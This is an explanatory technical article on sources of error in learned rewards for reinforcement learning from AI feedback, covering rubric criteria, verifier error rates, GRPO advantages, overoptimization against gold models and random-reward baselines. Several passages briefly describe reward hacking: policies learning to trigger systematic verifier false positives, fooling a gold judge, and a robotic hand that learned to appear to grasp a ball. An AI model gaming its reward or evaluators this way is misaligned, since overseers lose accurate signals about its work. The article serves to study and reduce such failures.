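# Sources of noise in learned reward models used for reinforcement learning from AI feedback

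## What a learned reward is made of and where errors enter

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model, called the policy, on scores that other language models give to its responses. The policy receives a prompt, such as a question or an instruction, and produces several responses. A scoring procedure assigns each response a number, called the reward. An update then adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely and responses like the lower-scoring ones less likely. Training repeats this cycle over many thousands of prompts.

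A program can score some tasks, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key or by running code against tests. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A question about chest pain or a request for an essay has no such answer key, so developers who want to train on these prompts have to use a model's judgement instead. The resulting score is a proxy reward, a learned approximation of what they want. Because the training update depends only on the score, a bad response that scores well by mistake makes that kind of response more common.

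### From fixed principles to a rubric for each prompt

RLAIF grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and a preference model learns to predict their choices. The preference model's score is then used as the reward. RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a model's. They wrote 16 principles in ordinary language, one of which favoured the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". For each pair of responses, they drew a principle at random and presented the pair to a feedback model as a multiple-choice question. The probabilities it gave the two options became training labels for a preference model. They mixed the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons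 about helpfulness.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels. But Bai and colleagues also found that, with too much training, some policies became overly harsh or answered most hostile prompts with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". We can't tell from a preference model's single score whether the principles favoured that phrase, the feedback model misapplied them, or the preference model learned the wrong pattern from sound labels.

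Later work made the criteria more specific and kept them available during scoring. In this research, a criterion is one yes/no requirement for a response to a given prompt. The criteria for one prompt form a rubric, or a checklist if they are unweighted. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a constitution as a prior distribution over criteria, fixed before any prompt is seen, and a rubric as what that distribution yields once the prompt is known. For the question about chest pain, a general principle of helpfulness might become a requirement that the response tell the user when to call an ambulance.

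A rubric's specificity seems to matter in practice. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on a fixed list of generic criteria (the response is concise, it contains correct information) and others on rubrics written for each prompt. The policy trained on the generic list did worse, which they attributed to the list missing the requirements and common mistakes of particular prompts.

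### Four steps from prompt to update

The learned reward starts with a model that writes the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o a reference answer for each medical or scientific prompt and had them write 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1 to turn each prompt into a numbered list of yes/no criteria before training, and kept the list fixed during training. One example prompt yields the criteria that the response has exactly three bullets, mentions Paris, and avoids the word "travel".

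A second model, the verifier (called a judge in many papers), then reads the prompt, a response and a criterion, and returns a verdict: 1 if the response meets the criterion, 0 if it does not. Cost is a major concern because, with ten criteria and 16 responses per prompt, a verifier that checks one criterion at a time must give 160 verdicts before the policy can learn anything from that prompt. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give expense as part of the reason weak verifiers remain common.

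The third step combines the verdicts into a score. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and $K$ criteria with weights $w_k$ and verdicts $v_k$, the usual formula is a weighted average:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,v_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so that prompts with long and short rubrics stay comparable. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for Essential criteria, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. If a rubric has one Essential and one Optional criterion, a response that meets only the Essential one scores 1.0/1.3, or about 0.77, and a response that meets only the Optional one scores about 0.23. With equal weights, the reward is the share of criteria that the response meets, which is the reward in *RubricArmor* (2026) and the simplest one in *Soft-SVeRL*. If the rubric has a single criterion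 and a program checks it, the formula gives the ordinary RLVR reward.

Some rubrics also list faults. Mahmoud and colleagues allow negative weights for these. A fault adds its absolute weight to the score when the verifier finds it absent, and the denominator sums the absolute weights. Gunjal and colleagues get the same effect by wording pitfalls positively ("the response avoids misinformation"). The wording determines whether a verifier's mistake is a wrong yes or a wrong no. If a verifier overlooks the word "travel" in a response, its answer is a wrong yes when the criterion reads "does not use the word 'travel'", and a wrong no when the criterion reads "uses the word 'travel'" and has a negative weight. The mistake raises the score in both cases. The definitions below assume the positive wording.

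Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one rating from 1 to 10 instead of separate verdicts. This produced their best results overall, but it leaves no list of verdicts to check.

In the last step, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) turns scores into updates. The algorithm comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. The policy produces a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. The advantage of response $i$ is

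$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of the response receives this same advantage. The update makes tokens more probable if their response has a positive advantage and less probable if it has a negative one. A clipping rule limits the size of each change, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses, and Gunjal and colleagues used groups of 16.

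Suppose the policy writes four responses to the Paris prompt, all of them about Paris. The first has three bullets and avoids the word "travel", so it scores 1. The second has three bullets but uses the word, and the third avoids the word but has only two bullets, so each scores 2/3. The fourth has two bullets and uses the word, so it scores 1/3. The mean is 2/3 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update favours the first response, which followed every rule, and discourages the fourth, which broke two.

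Because GRPO subtracts the group mean, only score differences within a group affect the advantages. A verifier that added 0.2 to every score would leave them unchanged. When all the responses in a group receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no learning signal, however good or bad the responses were. Reward errors therefore do harm by creating or erasing differences between responses to the same prompt.

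### Wrong criteria and wrong verdicts

The reward can be wrong because the criteria do not match what the developers want (criterion error), even if every verdict is correct. It can also be wrong because the verifier gave a wrong verdict (verifier error), even if the criteria are right.

The response with three good bullets that uses the banned word "travel" scores 2/3 under the true criteria and correct verdicts. If the model writing the rubric omits the ban and instead adds a criterion that the text be engaging, which it is, the verifier correctly marks all three criteria as met and the response scores 1. The response also scores 1 if the rubric is right but the verifier fails to detect the word.

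| Case | Criteria | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | three bullets; about Paris; no "travel" | yes, yes, no | 2/3 |
| Criterion error | three bullets; about Paris; engaging | yes, yes, yes (all correct) | 1 |
| Verifier error | three bullets; about Paris; no "travel" | yes, yes, yes (the last one wrong) | 1 |

The two errors cause the same inflation but need different repairs. If the criterion is missing, someone has to restore it to the rubric, because a stronger verifier would still agree that the text is engaging. If the verifier overlooked the word, the rubric needs no change, and a better verifier or a second reading might catch the mistake, though a simple text search would be enough for this criterion. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, makes the same distinction and notes that a better judge fixes only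 the wrong verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues use the terms "verifier failure" and "rubric-design limitations" for much the same division.

The two errors can also cancel. If the rubric lacks the ban on "travel" and the verifier wrongly decides that the text is dull, the response still scores the intended 2/3. A score that looks right is therefore weak evidence that the rubric and the verifier's decisions are correct.

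Criterion error includes badly chosen weights as well as missing requirements. A rubric that counts style as heavily as factual accuracy has a criterion error even when each item in it is sensible. When a model writes the rubric from a reference answer, a mistake in that answer can carry over into the criteria. Averaging the item scores raises a separate issue, because it gives credit for partial success even when only full success is useful to the person asking.

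The two errors are hard to tell apart when a criterion is loosely worded. Two careful verifiers could disagree about whether a text is "engaging" without either making a mistake. A criterion that combines two requirements causes similar trouble. Mahmoud and colleagues found that verifiers often accept a response that meets only one of the requirements. That is a verifier error by definition, but whoever wrote the rubric could have made it less likely by splitting the criterion.

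### Error rates and J

Two rates describe how often a verifier goes wrong. The false positive rate is the share of failing responses that it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of passing responses that it rejects. The same definitions apply criterion by criterion, with unmet and met criteria in place of failing and passing responses. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two into a single number that statisticians know as Youden's index:

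$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

A perfect verifier has $J=1$. At $J=0$, the verifier accepts good and bad responses at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information. A coin toss has $J=0$, and so does a verifier that accepts every response, since its false positive rate is 1 and its false negative rate is 0. When $J<0$, the verifier accepts bad responses at a higher rate than good ones.

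Dash and colleagues measured these quantities for the model GPT-OSS-20B on responses from a policy that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. Their prompts carried constraints that a rule-based program can check, which gave them an oracle, a standard that is correct by construction. The verifier said yes to 87.3% of the criteria that a response met and no to 71.7% of those it did not meet. Its false negative rate was therefore 12.7%, its false positive rate 28.3%, and $J$ was 0.59. One can read $J$ directly as a gap: a met criterion received a yes 87.3% of the time and an unmet one 28.3% of the time, 59 percentage points apart. Gupta and Joshi write this as an equation for the average verdict $v$ given the true status $v^*$ (1 for met, 0 for unmet), on the assumption that errors depend on nothing else:

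$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid v^*] = \text{false positive rate} + J\,v^*$$

The false positive rate is a constant, so GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. The remaining useful signal is the true status multiplied by $J$, which is why theories of training under verifier error treat $J$ as their central quantity.

Some published false positive rates don't use the number of failing cases as the denominator. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verifier GPT-4o-mini with the majority vote of three frontier models on medical criteria, and report 82.9% agreement, 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. These figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts. Calculating $J$ from them requires knowing what share of the criteria the responses actually met. $J$ would be about 0.66 if the responses met half of the criteria, but about 0.40 if they met four fifths, with a false positive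 rate above 50% among failing cases.

The value of $J$ also depends on what counts as failing. Rad and colleagues classify a response as good or bad by whether it actually solves the task, so a wrong program that passes an incomplete set of tests is a false positive. Measured this way, on whole responses and against what the developers want, $J$ reflects both gaps in the criteria and mistakes in applying them. *Soft-SVeRL* measures $J$ on each criterion separately, so it reflects only the verifier's mistakes. With the Paris rubric that lacks the ban on "travel", a verifier could reach $J=1$ on every criterion and the response containing that word would still score 1.

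### Random and systematic error

Researchers use the word "noise" for any departure of the learned reward from the intended one. Some of these errors are haphazard, as the word suggests, and average out over many samples, but others recur whenever a response has a certain feature. Rad and colleagues model noise as a pair of rates at which the verifier flips the true label, and they also warn that supervision by AI models can introduce systematic biases.

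Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, given the true status of the response, it is independent of the prompt and the response. They call it systematic if something about the response makes the error more likely, for instance a certain word or layout. Training can teach a policy to provoke systematic errors but not random ones, because nothing the policy writes makes a random error more likely. A systematic false positive is exploitable when the policy produces the feature behind it often enough for training to reinforce that feature. $J$ does not capture this distinction, because two verifiers with the same error rates can differ in whether their errors are random or systematic.

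Criterion errors are nearly always systematic in this sense. A model that writes thousands of rubrics may omit requirements in no particular pattern, but when the rubric stays fixed during training, as in *Soft-SVeRL*, every response to an affected prompt is scored against the same incomplete rubric. Verifier errors can be random or systematic. A verifier might miss the word "travel" once and catch it on a second reading, or it might miss it every time.

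The four responses to the Paris prompt, all engaging and about Paris, show how each possibility affects the update. Each cell gives the score, then the advantage.

| Response | Intended reward | Ban missing from the rubric | Verifier misses "travel" once, in the three-bullet response | Verifier always misses "travel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bullets, no "travel" | 1; +1.41 | 1; +1.00 | 1; +0.90 | 1; +1.00 |
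| Three bullets, uses "travel" | 2/3; 0 | 1; +1.00 | 1; +0.90 | 1; +1.00 |
| Two bullets, no "travel" | 2/3; 0 | 2/3; −1.00 | 2/3; −0.30 | 2/3; −1.00 |
| Two bullets, uses "travel" | 1/3; −1.41 | 2/3; −1.00 | 1/3; −1.51 | 2/3; −1.00 |

When the verifier misses a single banned word, all four advantages change because they are computed from the same mean and standard deviation. The advantage of the response that followed every instruction falls by about a third, even though the verifier judged that response correctly. In another batch, the verifier might make the error on a different response or not make it at all, and over many updates its correct verdicts can still push the policy away from the banned word.

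If the rubric omits the ban, the policy learns to write three bullets but gets no push to avoid "travel". A verifier that always misses the word produces the same scores and advantages, so collecting more rewards can't show which fault is present. Finding out requires reading the rubric and checking the verdicts against it, or replacing either the rubric or the verifier while keeping the other fixed.

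## Rule-based checks, gold models and expert panels as reference rewards

Researchers can identify errors in a learned reward only by comparing it with a reference reward that they trust more. One method runs both rewards on the same fixed set of responses and counts the disagreements, which gives error rates and $J$. Another trains one policy on each reward and compares the two policies. Both methods count every disagreement against the learned reward, even when the reference is wrong. The quality of the reference therefore limits what researchers can conclude about errors.

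### Rules that a program can check

Deterministic programs are the most trusted references. For instruction following, the standard one is IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues released in 2023. Its 541 prompts use 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a set number of bullets. To check a response to the Paris prompt from the previous section, a program counts the bullets and searches for "Paris" and "travel". It returns the same result every time it checks the same response.

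Dash and colleagues used rules of this kind only for measurement and trained the policy on a language model's verdicts. A later section covers what happened when they varied the checklist and the verifier. Under their reference, a response succeeded only if it met every constraint, while the training reward gave partial credit. A response that meets two of three constraints gets 0 from such a reference and 2/3 from the checklist, even if every verdict is correct. So part of the difference between the two rewards comes from the averaging, not from errors in the checklist or the verifier's verdicts.

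A response can also pass the rules without being a good answer. Three bullets that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel" pass even if they give the wrong opening hours for the Louvre. IFEval can measure how often a verifier miscounts bullets or overlooks a word, but not whether it recognises dangerous medical advice, because no short program can identify such advice.

Unit tests have a similar gap because they run a program only on chosen inputs, so a wrong program passes if it happens to be right on those. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, lowered measured pass rates by up to 28.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses bugs from real software projects, an automated attacker found wrong patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks. But added tests can also reject correct programs. For MBPP, another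 programming benchmark, the original tests accepted 15.3% of samples that an extended set rejected, and inspection found that only about half of those samples were wrong.

Criterion error is possible even with a formal proof. Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement. But as Gupta and Joshi point out, that statement may not express the problem someone meant to pose.

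### How often answer checkers are wrong

Answer checkers for mathematics seem safer, since they only have to decide whether the policy's answer equals the one in an answer key. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used checkers on answers from a strong open model, using GPT-4o to decide which answers were correct. They report precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts (one minus the false negative rate). The maths recall figures below are averages over four datasets.

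| Checker | Precision, maths | Recall, maths | Precision, general science | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

An answer that one of these programs accepts is almost certainly right, but the programs also reject many right answers because of how they are written. One checker, for example, rejected 45° when the answer key was π/4. If half of the answers are correct, the Hugging Face checker's figures imply a $J$ of about 0.92 in maths and 0.46 in general science. The science figure is below the 0.59 that Dash and colleagues measured for a language model on checkable instructions. The tasks differ too much to rank the two, but a deterministic program can still make errors.

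Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the harder problems that only those models solve. A checker that is accurate at the start of training may therefore become less accurate as the policy improves. Rejecting correct answers also reduces the gains from training. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the Hugging Face checker's verdicts, its average over six maths benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0. When a small language model rechecked every answer the checker had rejected, the average reached 57.3. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the score rose from 36.4 to 41.4 with rules alone and to 45.0 with the small model added.

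GPT-4o supplied the labels in the table, so some of the errors attributed to the checkers could be its own. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided this problem by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that preserve their mathematical meaning, for example by adding a full stop. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore a false negative, and no judge is needed to identify it. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of these configurations were settings of the same library. They accepted 53.8% and 79.9%, and disagreed on 49.9% of the cases.

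Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of these failures in the library's default setting. Xin also found a false positive that averages would not reveal. One checker allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one if the correct number was at least 10,000, and rejected every such answer otherwise. This error is entirely systematic, in the sense used in the previous section.

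These percentages don't predict training results. Xin ran no training, and the test added stray full stops more often than real policies do. Xin also scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle, so the four figures are based on somewhat different cases.

Developers of reasoning models have had the same problem. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) says that its developers inspected several checkers by hand and dropped two, and that the one they used most still errs on unusual formats and on problems with several answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares policies trained with a rule-based checker and with a model-based verifier, and finds that a strong model-based verifier mattered much more when the answers were hard to check. Rule-based checkers work best on short numerical answers, where a learned reward is least needed.

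### Gold models

For most open-ended requests, no program can supply the reference. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth, because measuring a preference model's errors throughout training would have taken far too many human labels. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then trained a policy on a proxy's score and recorded the gold score, which was not used in the updates.

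The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. They plotted it against the distance between the trained policy and its starting point, $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$. The KL divergence under the root measures how much the policy's distribution over responses has changed. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gain in gold score:

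$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ governs the early gain, and $\beta$ governs how fast it erodes. The gold score peaks at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, with a height of $\beta d^*$, and returns to its starting value at $e\,d^*$, about 2.7 times as far out. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, it peaks at about 1.8 when $d$ is 4.5 and returns to its starting value when $d$ is 12.2. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. In their fits, $\alpha$ hardly depended on proxy size, while $\beta$ shrank as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy gave a later and higher peak.

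Random error alone has trouble explaining the fall. Suppose the gold score has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_g^2$, and the proxy score $s$ adds independent noise with a mean of zero and variance $\sigma_n^2$. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then partly means choosing lucky noise, but the expected gold score still goes up:

$$\text{expected gold score}=\mu+\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_n^2}\,(s-\mu)$$

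If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of gold score, but the gold score does not fall as the proxy score rises. This result assumes that gold scores are normally distributed and that the noise is normal or tightly bounded. Noise with a different distribution could still make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute falling gold scores mostly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained on data where longer answers were better keeps rewarding length after added length stops improving the answers.

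The design's main weakness is that it treats the gold model as correct by definition. If the gold model scores a confident tone above a correct answer, a proxy that does the same is counted as accurate. The experiment therefore measures how well the proxy matches its labels, but not whether those labels match what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also note that reward models' errors may be correlated, in which case results from this synthetic setting might not carry over to human labels.

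Later work kept the design and added a law for the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the attainable gain grew roughly as

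$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the data can't support further gains, and moving the policy further risks overoptimization. More labels help only slowly, since going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises $\log M$ from 9.2 to 11.5 and the limit on the gain by about 12%. Aouad and colleagues tested the law by picking the highest-scoring of $N$ responses and by reweighting the initial policy, not by reinforcement learning, so the law does not replace the earlier formula. They also cite a 2024 study that found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

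### Stronger judges and human labels

In training with rubrics, the gold model is usually a stronger judge or a panel of stronger judges. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, used the majority vote of three frontier models as their reference. A panel can correct errors made by individual members. If three judges each err on 10% of cases, the majority errs on 2.8% when their errors are independent, but still on 10% when they all make the same errors.

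Real judges' votes seem to be substantially correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges are worth about two independent votes. Under the usual formula for correlated votes, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, that implies a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.44, and three judges with this correlation would be worth about 1.6 votes. A panel that regrades responses against the same rubric also inherits any errors in the rubric's criteria. A policy can also learn to fool the gold judge as well as the one it trains on, as a later section describes.

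Judging is easier with an answer key. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o one when they used it to label fixed responses and to recheck the policy's answers during training. To test GPT-4o's reliability, they had two people independently judge 1,000 examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.93. This is good evidence that GPT-4o can judge whether two answers match, but much weaker evidence about how it would grade an essay, where there is no reference answer. The annotators were classmates working from the same prompt as GPT-4o, so the test also involved no outside expertise.

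Experts can judge what the other references leave out, such as whether a criterion was worth including. They are too slow and expensive to score every response in training, so in practice they audit a cheaper reference on a sample. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes such an audit of a program that checks scientific computing tasks. On 1,200 cases with known labels, the program wrongly accepted three outputs and wrongly rejected six. All six wrong rejections involved geometrically identical surfaces with different meshes. Two annotators then judged 200 cases without seeing the labels or the program's decisions.

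Even if the annotators had found no mistakes in a sample of 200, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence), and a policy in training produces enough responses to encounter much rarer errors. Human labels are sometimes wrong, too. Gupta and Joshi report errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large set of human judgements on the steps of maths solutions. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

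### Random rewards as a floor

An oracle reward shows how much a policy could gain from correct feedback. Researchers also need to know how much it would gain from a reward that carries no information, which can be a large amount. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO and random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward has $J=0$, so information in the reward can't explain the 21.4-point gain.

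Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping rule, which stops raising a token's probability once it passes a fixed multiple of its old value, often 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches that limit at 0.024, but a token at 0.9 never reaches it because the limit would be 1.08. Random increases and decreases therefore don't cancel out, and on average the policy does more of what it already tended to do. This model tended to reason in computer code without running it, and the share of responses that did so rose from 65% to over 90%. Models from the Llama3 and OLMo2 families often gained nothing from the same rewards.

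Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They derive a bound on the clipping effect and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the policy anything useful. Clipping makes the policy more deterministic, but in their experiments this did not guarantee better answers. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that the outcome depends on how accurate the policy already is, because an accurate policy writes few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

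Another explanation for the gains is that the model had already seen the test problems in training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero. Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. Correct rewards improved performance steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to the model retrieving memorised answers.

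Part of the improvement may not be real. Wu and colleagues found that the usual chat template lowered the untrained Qwen model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score to its level without the template. In an undated post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. Most of the papers reported starting scores well below the official or standardized ones, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than a properly evaluated untrained one.

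Memorised answers and low starting scores probably account for much of the 21.4 points, but random rewards can help without memorisation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model on synthetic arithmetic problems. The earlier checkpoint came from the end of pre-training, and the later one from soon after the developers had switched to more curated data. Both checkpoints were trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, 16 times each. With responses from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. With responses from the later checkpoint, the later one gained 13.7 and the earlier one 2.9. Since the responses and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the model being trained, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based only on how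 many wrong answers get rewarded.

Gains vary widely between runs, however. The 4.5-point average includes one run that rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, and the other 15 runs gained an average of about 0.4 points. A study with only a few runs could miss such a result or mistake it for a typical one. Gains also depend on the prompt. When Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. A floor therefore can't be taken from another paper, and measuring it requires several random-reward runs from the same checkpoint on the same prompts.

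### Headroom recovered and fair comparisons

With an oracle run for comparison, a single number can express how much of the possible improvement a learned reward delivers. If $S$ is the score on a test, headroom recovered is the gain from the learned reward divided by the gain from the oracle reward:

$$H=\frac{S_{\text{learned}}-S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{oracle}}-S_{\text{start}}}$$

The share of headroom that a learned reward recovers means little without the result for random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards gain 21.4 of a possible 29.1 points, or 74% of the headroom. A learned reward that gained 25 points in the same experiment would recover 86%, but it would beat random rewards by only 3.6 points out of a possible 7.7.

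Headroom also depends heavily on the starting score. If a better prompt alone could raise the untrained model's score by 15 points, the gains would shrink to 6.4 and 14.1 points, and the share of headroom recovered with random rewards would drop from 74% to 45%.

The share of the gain recovered can also exceed 100%, which usually means that the oracle was inaccurate. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, combining the rules with a second model recovered 116% of the gain from the rules alone in maths and 172% in general science. The rule-based reward rejected so many correct answers that the gain from using it alone was no longer an upper limit.

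For a fair comparison, the runs should share a starting checkpoint, prompts, number of responses per prompt and number of steps, and researchers should repeat them with several random seeds. Each reward also needs the same amount of tuning. If researchers tune the learning rate for the learned reward and reuse it for the oracle, they may underestimate the oracle's gain and overestimate the headroom recovered.

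When to stop training matters because a learned reward can help at first and do harm later, as in the gold-model experiments. Huang and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint, and by that measure one of their learned verifiers recovered 104% of the headroom, although accuracy in that run later collapsed. A score at a fixed step, or at a checkpoint chosen on separate validation data, would be closer to what a developer without an oracle could achieve.

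Finally, the test should not just repeat the check used in training. If the oracle run trains on IFEval's rules and the test applies the same types of rule, the policy scores higher for having learned the quirks of those programs, and the learned reward looks worse than it is. If the verifier that gave the reward also grades the test, the learned reward looks better than it is. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which unit tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20.

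## Errors in generated criteria

Comparing a learned reward with an oracle shows how much the reward loses overall, but not which part of it causes the loss. The rubric is the first part to check. A model usually writes the rubric for a prompt once, before training starts, so a mistake in it affects the score of every response to that prompt.

### How a model writes a rubric

The simplest method is to give a model the prompt and some rules for writing good criteria. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4.1 such rules. Each criterion should test one thing, have an objective answer, and contain whatever the verifier needs to check it. "Mentions the capital of Canada" breaks the last rule because the verifier would have to know the capital, so the criterion should name Ottawa. The model also gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 3. As a rule of thumb, a response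 should fail about half of the criteria, since criteria that every response meets cannot separate good responses from bad ones.

A criterion that contains the answer is easier for the verifier to check, but the rubric writer has to get that answer right. If it wrongly writes "Toronto", the reward favours responses that say Toronto, even if the verifier makes no mistakes. Giving the writer a reference answer, as Gunjal and colleagues did for every prompt, reduces this risk because the writer can extract requirements from that answer instead of solving the problem itself.

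Sample responses also show the writer which mistakes and omissions models actually make. Some pipelines combine criteria from several writers. *RubricHub* (2026), a dataset of about 110,000 entries, pools criteria from several models that follow written principles, then makes the criteria more demanding.

### Six kinds of fault

Suppose a user writes, "I've had chest pain since this morning. What should I do?" A generated rubric could go wrong in at least six ways.

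| Fault | Example | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | No criterion about calling an ambulance | A response without this advice loses nothing |
| Spurious requirement | "Reminds the user to drink enough water" | Irrelevant advice earns credit |
| Merged requirements | "Says to call an ambulance and lists warning signs" | One verdict has to cover two pieces of advice |
| Over-split requirement | Separate criteria for sweating, nausea and arm pain | A list of symptoms counts three times |
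| False requirement | "Says that pain lasting under an hour is harmless" | Correct advice loses credit and dangerous advice gains it |
| Wrong weight | Politeness counts as much as the ambulance | Courtesy makes up for a missed emergency |

Splitting a requirement into several criteria increases its share of the score if each new criterion keeps the original weight. In a rubric with two equally weighted criteria, each accounts for half of the score. If the writer splits one of them into three and gives each the original weight, those three together account for three quarters of the score.

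When a criterion merges several requirements, a strict verifier gives no credit to a response that meets only some of them. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li et al., 2025) uses the grading prompt from HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Under this prompt, the verifier must answer no if any part of a criterion is unmet, but must treat items after "such as" or "including" as examples. A small change in wording can therefore determine whether a response must list every warning sign or only one.

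*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) uses similar categories and adds "hackable" and "rigid" criteria. Its experiments introduced faults into clean rubrics and used GPT-5.5 to score the results. Hackable, rigid and misaligned criteria showed up most clearly in the scores, and the effects were similar in size with three judge models from other developers. A second model can therefore probably catch many bad criteria if it is prompted to check for them.

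Missing requirements are harder to notice, because every criterion in the rubric may look sensible. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric's only criterion is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. A response that meets this criterion gets full marks even if it adds an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid, and it gets nothing extra for adding the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

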